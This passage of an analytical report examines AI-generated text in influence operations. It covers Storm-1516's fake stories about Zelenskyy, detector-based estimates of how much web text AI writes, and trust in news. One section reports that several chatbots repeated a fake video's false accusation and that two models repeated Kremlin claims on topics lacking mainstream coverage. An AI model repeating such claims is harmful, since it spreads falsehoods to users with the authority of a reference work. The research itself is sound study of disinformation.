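DC Weekly belonged to a campaign that Microsoft later named Storm-1516. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that the campaign has been publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), the campaign's staff are thought to include former employees of Yevgeny Prigozhin's troll factory, the Internet Research Agency.

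If so, these veterans of the troll farm did not use language models to rebuild it. Viginum, a French government unit, examined 77 of the campaign's stories and found that it occasionally used a fake account to plant one, then paid influencers with large followings to spread it. Raterink thought this approach more promising than bots. Viginum found no widespread use of bots in the campaign.

Warren, Linvill and Saucier measured what this achieved in *State-sponsored agenda setting* (2026). They followed 11 invented stories, released between July 2023 and December 2024, about extravagant purchases by Zelenskyy or his wife. The stories were suited to tracking by keyword because they contained words that almost nobody had used in connection with the couple. Linvill explained in Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026) that nobody could discuss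 the invented shopping trip to Cartier without writing "Cartier".

For each story, the researchers counted the posts on X that contained both the name and a keyword, then divided by all posts that contained the name. They did this for the four weeks before the release, the week that began on the day of release, and the four weeks after, which gave 99 observations. Then they fitted the equation

y = a + B0·Week0 + B1·Week1 + B2·Week2 + B3·Week3 + B4·Week4 + e

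y is a story's share of posts in a given week, a is its usual share before release, and e is the remaining variation. Each Week term equals 1 in its own week and 0 otherwise, so B0 is the average rise in the week of release. The researchers repeated the analysis for Google searches. They also had a language model classify 40,000 posts to see whether talk of corruption rose overall or the new stories only replaced older accusations.

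| Period | Posts on X with keywords | Posts on X alleging corruption | Google searches with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

A new story accounted for almost 8 percent of posts about Zelenskyy on X for a week, or roughly 40,000 posts at an average of 75,000 a day. Talk of corruption rose by two thirds but returned to normal a week later. New stories were released in 11 of the 78 weeks, which raised corruption's average share of the talk over the whole period by just under one percentage point, or about a tenth of its usual level.

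The method assumes that nothing else made the same words more common in the same weeks, which is more plausible for "Bugatti" than for general words about corruption. Fake accounts could have inflated the counts, but the result held when the researchers excluded posts from the fifth of users with the fewest followers, and the rise in searches suggests that real people were curious.

None of this isolates the effect of AI text, because influencers spread the stories and the researchers did not compare AI-written stories with human-written ones. They also didn't measure whether anyone believed the stories. The study is good evidence that an operation can change what people talk about once it has paid for distribution.

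It also casts doubt on DiResta's argument that text is dangerous because it escapes investigation. Journalists fact-checked nearly all of these stories, often quickly, and the stories spread anyway. Posts alleging corruption outnumbered posts debunking the allegations by more than 27 to 1. Fact-checks may work on people who read them, as Dan found with videos, but few people on X would have come across one.

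### The 2016 campaign again

Warren and colleagues think their result changes how to interpret the research on Russia's 2016 campaign. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that, at the campaign's height, 400 people at the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, and that an estimated 126 million people saw them on Facebook alone.

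The studies that found no effect on attitudes or voting compared Twitter users who had seen the agency's tweets with similar users who had not. Warren and colleagues object that people in the second group could have heard the same stories from someone else, so the comparison could miss part of the effect. The objection is reasonable, but it does not show that the tweets had an effect.

They also suggest that propaganda can work without changing voters' minds. If politicians see an opinion everywhere online, they may conclude that their supporters hold it and act accordingly. Such a false majority would have a much smaller audience than the one DiResta had in mind, and might need fewer fake voices. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine. But she already opposed the aid, and the study did not test whether such stories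 change politicians' views of what voters think.

### Text and video in the 2026 midterms

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). X called the accounts inauthentic, but that doesn't establish that AI wrote their posts. The best reason to suspect it is OpenAI's June report, which described fake accounts on X posting comments written by ChatGPT on the same subject. The two sets of accounts may overlap, but a shared topic doesn't prove it.

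DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, warned against reading too much into the 200,000. "Evidence of effort is not evidence of impact," she wrote. She cited six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 percent) received no likes. These networks predate ChatGPT, so better writing might have helped them a little.

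On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, which had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in the previous election cycle. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) lists three Democratic Senate candidates among the campaign's targets in 2026.

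On this evidence, video did more than text, and the fake video's release just before a vote fits the pattern DiResta described in 2020. But the comparison is biased toward video because it sets one of the year's most successful fake videos against ordinary tweets, and most fake videos may go unwatched too. View counts also don't show whether anyone changed their vote.

The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the video's false claim in text. So did Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, which cited pages that did not mention the matter. Brandt argues that AI has thus become a way to distribute propaganda as well as produce it, although Storm-1516 may not have planned this.

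The chatbots' answers spread a falsehood, but they differ from the deepfake text that DiResta warned about. No propagandist wrote them, and nobody could mistake them for the opinions of many ordinary people. They carry the authority of a reference work and reach users without fake accounts. NewsGuard tested what the chatbots would answer but did not measure how many people asked about the rumor. Anyone who did ask had probably heard it already, so the chatbots may have confirmed it more often than they introduced it.

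The problem is worst where reliable coverage is missing, because a chatbot that searches the web finds only the propagandists' pages. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. Given that choice of topics, the figure doesn't measure how chatbots answer in general. But a newly invented scandal also lacks mainstream coverage until journalists have had time to write about it.

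## How common AI text is and what has happened to trust

DiResta's Atlantic essay forecast an almost infinite supply of machine-written propaganda. Several research teams have since estimated how much of the web's text AI wrote, though nobody can count the propaganda across the whole web. Their figures for 2025 and 2026 range from about 2 percent of Reddit replies to half of new articles. The estimates differ partly because the teams sampled different kinds of text and partly because they handled the errors of AI detectors differently.

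### From detector to estimate

A detector gives each text a score, and researchers choose a threshold above which they count the text as AI-written. Every detector flags some human texts (false positives) and misses some AI texts. If p is the true share of AI texts, s the share of AI texts the detector catches, and r the share of human texts it wrongly flags, then the share it flags is

f = s·p + r·(1 − p)

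which gives p = (f − r)/(s − r).

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how often Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, mistakes human text for AI text and how often it misses AI text. It flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages archived before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online. It caught 72 percent of the AI texts in a standard test set.

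If AI wrote 200 of 10,000 pages, the detector would catch 144 of them but also flag 441 of the 9,800 human pages, giving a raw estimate of 5.9 percent when the true share is 2 percent. If AI wrote 2,000 of the pages, the detector would catch 1,440 and wrongly flag 360, giving a raw estimate of 18 percent when the true share is 20 percent. The raw estimate is too high when AI text is rare, because false positives outnumber misses, and becomes too low once AI text is common enough for misses to outnumber false positives.

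The rarity of AI text also makes it risky to accuse an individual text of being AI-generated. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives the example of a web where 5 percent of sites are mostly AI text. A detector that caught every one of those sites and flagged only 1 percent of the human sites would still be wrong about one in six of the sites it flagged.

### How much of the web AI has written

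Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for both kinds of error, using separate error rates for different languages and types of site. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same detector on English pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* and reported the uncorrected share. Two other teams looked only at new material. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English websites from the Internet Archive for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers articles and listicles.

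| Source | What the researchers counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
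| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

The two estimates for English pages, 10 and 33 percent, are hard to reconcile. The formula raises Pew's raw share only to about 13 percent, assuming 1 percent false positives (roughly what Pew saw before ChatGPT) and 72 percent of AI texts caught. Pew's threshold was apparently stricter, so it may have caught less than 72 percent of AI text. Visokay and colleagues also kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes pages that are mostly menus. Until someone compares the two methods directly, the best available estimate for English pages is between a tenth and a third.

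The figures for new material are closer together, although Pew's is based only on the 10 to 15 percent of pages that carry a publication date. All the figures may be too low if detectors are not keeping up with newer AI tools. The tool from He and Govindan, which relies on a free detector, recognized none of the 67 sites they made with Wix's updated AI website builder in September 2026. Pangram's commercial detector recognized all 67, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000.

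Graphite found that AI's share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of the web as a whole has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. These findings can both be true, because if half of new pages are AI text, the share across a mostly human-written web will keep rising toward half. However, a steady share of new articles doesn't explain why that growth sped up.

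Graphite suspects that publishers held back because AI articles do poorly in search. Evidence from He and Govindan suggests otherwise, at least for Bing. In 2025 they ran 10,000 how-to queries, and for 44 percent of them the top ten results included at least one site made up mostly of AI text. Bing ranked such sites almost as high as others.

AI text is most common on sites that few important sites link to. In August 2026, it appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6 percent of pages in the most connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but they suggest that much of the new AI text has the distribution problem Raterink described.

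### Commercial text and deception

Most of this writing has an ordinary commercial purpose. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6 percent of the sites dominated by AI text, compared with 59.9 percent of other sites. Many of the AI-dominated sites belong to businesses such as plumbers and clinics that want text for their web pages. Most of the prevalence estimates also count text that people wrote and then edited with AI.

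Some of the commercial text is deceptive. Eighteen sites that shared one advertising account had published more than 290,000 posts on narrow subjects such as eggs. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites mass-produced deepfake text under personas much like those of an influence operation, apparently to sell advertising. They show that the capacity DiResta described exists, but they are little evidence of how much propagandists use it.

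### Newspapers and social media

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged 9.1 percent as partly or wholly AI-written. The rate was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but false positives probably don't explain the result. Even at the 1.8 percent error rate that Graphite measured for Pangram on older web articles, only about a fifth of the flags would be wrong.

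DiResta had warned of fake op-eds. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces were more than six times as likely as news articles to be flagged for AI use (4.5 against 0.7 percent). But many of the flagged pieces carried the names of real, prominent guest authors, including senators and chief executives, so readers could still know whose opinion they were reading even if they were mistaken about how it was written.

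Comment sections matter more for creating a false majority, and AI text appears to be scarce there. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 in *Machines in the Crowd?*. In the communities devoted to discussion, the highest monthly AI share of comments was 1.28 percent, in r/politics in September 2023. The researchers counted only comments that the detector rated as almost certainly AI-generated, and they excluded comments under 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they could not detect the one-line replies that an operator might prefer. A monthly average could also hide a small operation that floods a single thread.

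More recent figures come from Pangram itself, which flagged 41 percent of LinkedIn posts over 250 words as AI-generated and classified 98 percent of Reddit replies as human-written, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* explains that Pangram collected the posts through a browser extension. The data reflect what people saw, which web archives cannot show, but people who install an AI detector may not read the same things as everyone else.

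### Trust in news

Nearly all of the recent decline in trust in news came before AI text was common. In the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, which surveys people in dozens of countries early each year, the share who said they trust most news most of the time fell from 44 percent in 2021 to 42 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2023, and it was still 40 percent in 2025. If AI text were destroying trust, trust should have fallen fastest after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

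Trust can fall in particular countries even if the international average does not. DiResta was also at least as concerned about trust in strangers online as about trust in the press. Where trust has fallen, a repeated survey cannot establish why, because politicians' attacks on journalists, the pandemic and changes in where people get their news all overlapped with the spread of AI text.

Most of the US adults surveyed by Dolezal and colleagues said they were seeing more false information as AI text spread. When the researchers checked monthly samples of websites, they found no significant link between the share of AI text and the rate of false statements, but with only 33 months of data they could easily have missed a modest effect. Russell and colleagues ran a more direct test by comparing individual newspaper articles. They found invented claims 8.2 times as often in articles flagged as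 AI-generated as in those classed as human.

People's beliefs about AI text may depend as much on their general view of AI as on anything they have read. Among respondents who took a side in Dolezal and colleagues' survey, 88 percent of infrequent AI users agreed that AI text was having the harmful effects described, compared with 76 percent of regular users.

Russell and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 56 percent of Americans said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it. Readers seldom know, because in a sample of 200 flagged articles, 96.5 percent of the authors did not disclose AI use. The survey question also does not measure how AI text affects trust in articles that people wrote. To isolate that effect, researchers could tell a random half of participants how common AI text is and then ask everyone to rate the same human-written articles.

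Suspicion sometimes falls on named writers. Visokay and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI.

### Denying true reports

Experiments have measured the liar's dividend, a more specific form of lost trust. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, some followed by a politician's false claim that the story was fake. These claims won back support when the scandal was reported in writing, but largely failed when it was shown on video. They did not lower trust in the media generally.

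This result partly supports DiResta's ranking and partly undercuts it. Text is easier to deny than video, so doubt about text does more to protect a guilty politician. But a forged written accusation may also do less damage than a forged video, because its target can deny it more convincingly. The politicians in these experiments were disputing news reports, so the results do not show how people respond to a crowd of fake commenters. Video may also become easier to deny as people get used to convincing fakes.

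A false denial can fail outside the laboratory too. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, who in July 2023 dismissed a genuine audio recording as AI-made. Among 105 of the most-liked comments under his statement, 91.4 percent expressed distrust of it. Distrust was nearly as common (82.1 percent) under a post that presented a fake recording of an army commander as real. Commenters mentioned the poster's reputation far more often than signs of AI, so their skepticism may have had little to do with an ability to spot fakes.

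### What experts fear

For *The Verification Crisis*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 21 experts to rate types of AI disinformation from 1 (not a threat) to 7 (severe). Video scored 6.4, text 6.1, cloned voices 5.9 and images 5.8. The experts' reasons for fearing text resemble DiResta's. A professor of cybersecurity thought large numbers of text bots had the most impact on society, and an AI researcher considered personalized persuasion more dangerous than a fake video, which someone can debunk. Those who stressed video cited its shock value and the doubt it casts on all visual evidence.

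The data are not enough to establish the ranking. Loth and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn searches, citation counts, conference programs and referrals, and two thirds of the group came from Europe. They ran no significance test, and the gap is tiny. The gap would nearly have disappeared if six of the 21 had rated text one point higher. The 54 experts in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* put text last overall.

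The smaller group also rated five countermeasures. Media literacy came first at 4.8 out of 7, and detection software came last at 3.4. This order is similar to the preference in the Montreal summary of DiResta's Wired essay. But some of the experts warned that literacy campaigns can make people distrust everything.

### Verified identity

LinkedIn has moved partly toward the identity checks that DiResta expected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports that the company was strengthening verification of profiles and pages after blocking billions of automated comment attempts. But with the new button, LinkedIn is asking users to judge the content, which DiResta thought they would give up doing.

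Identity checks can expose fake personas, but they do not stop real people from posting AI text. LinkedIn members generally post under their own names, yet LinkedIn had the highest share of AI text among the long posts Pangram scanned. Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms, had very little AI text in its replies.

Dolezal and colleagues suggest going further, with cryptographic proof of human origin and recommendation systems that reward it. Platforms could then silence anonymous writers without banning them, because writers ranked below verified ones would lose much of their audience. A "proof of personhood" could reduce this problem by confirming that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. Anonymous authors would still depend on whoever issues the proof, and the influencers Storm-1516 pays would pass the check because they are real people.
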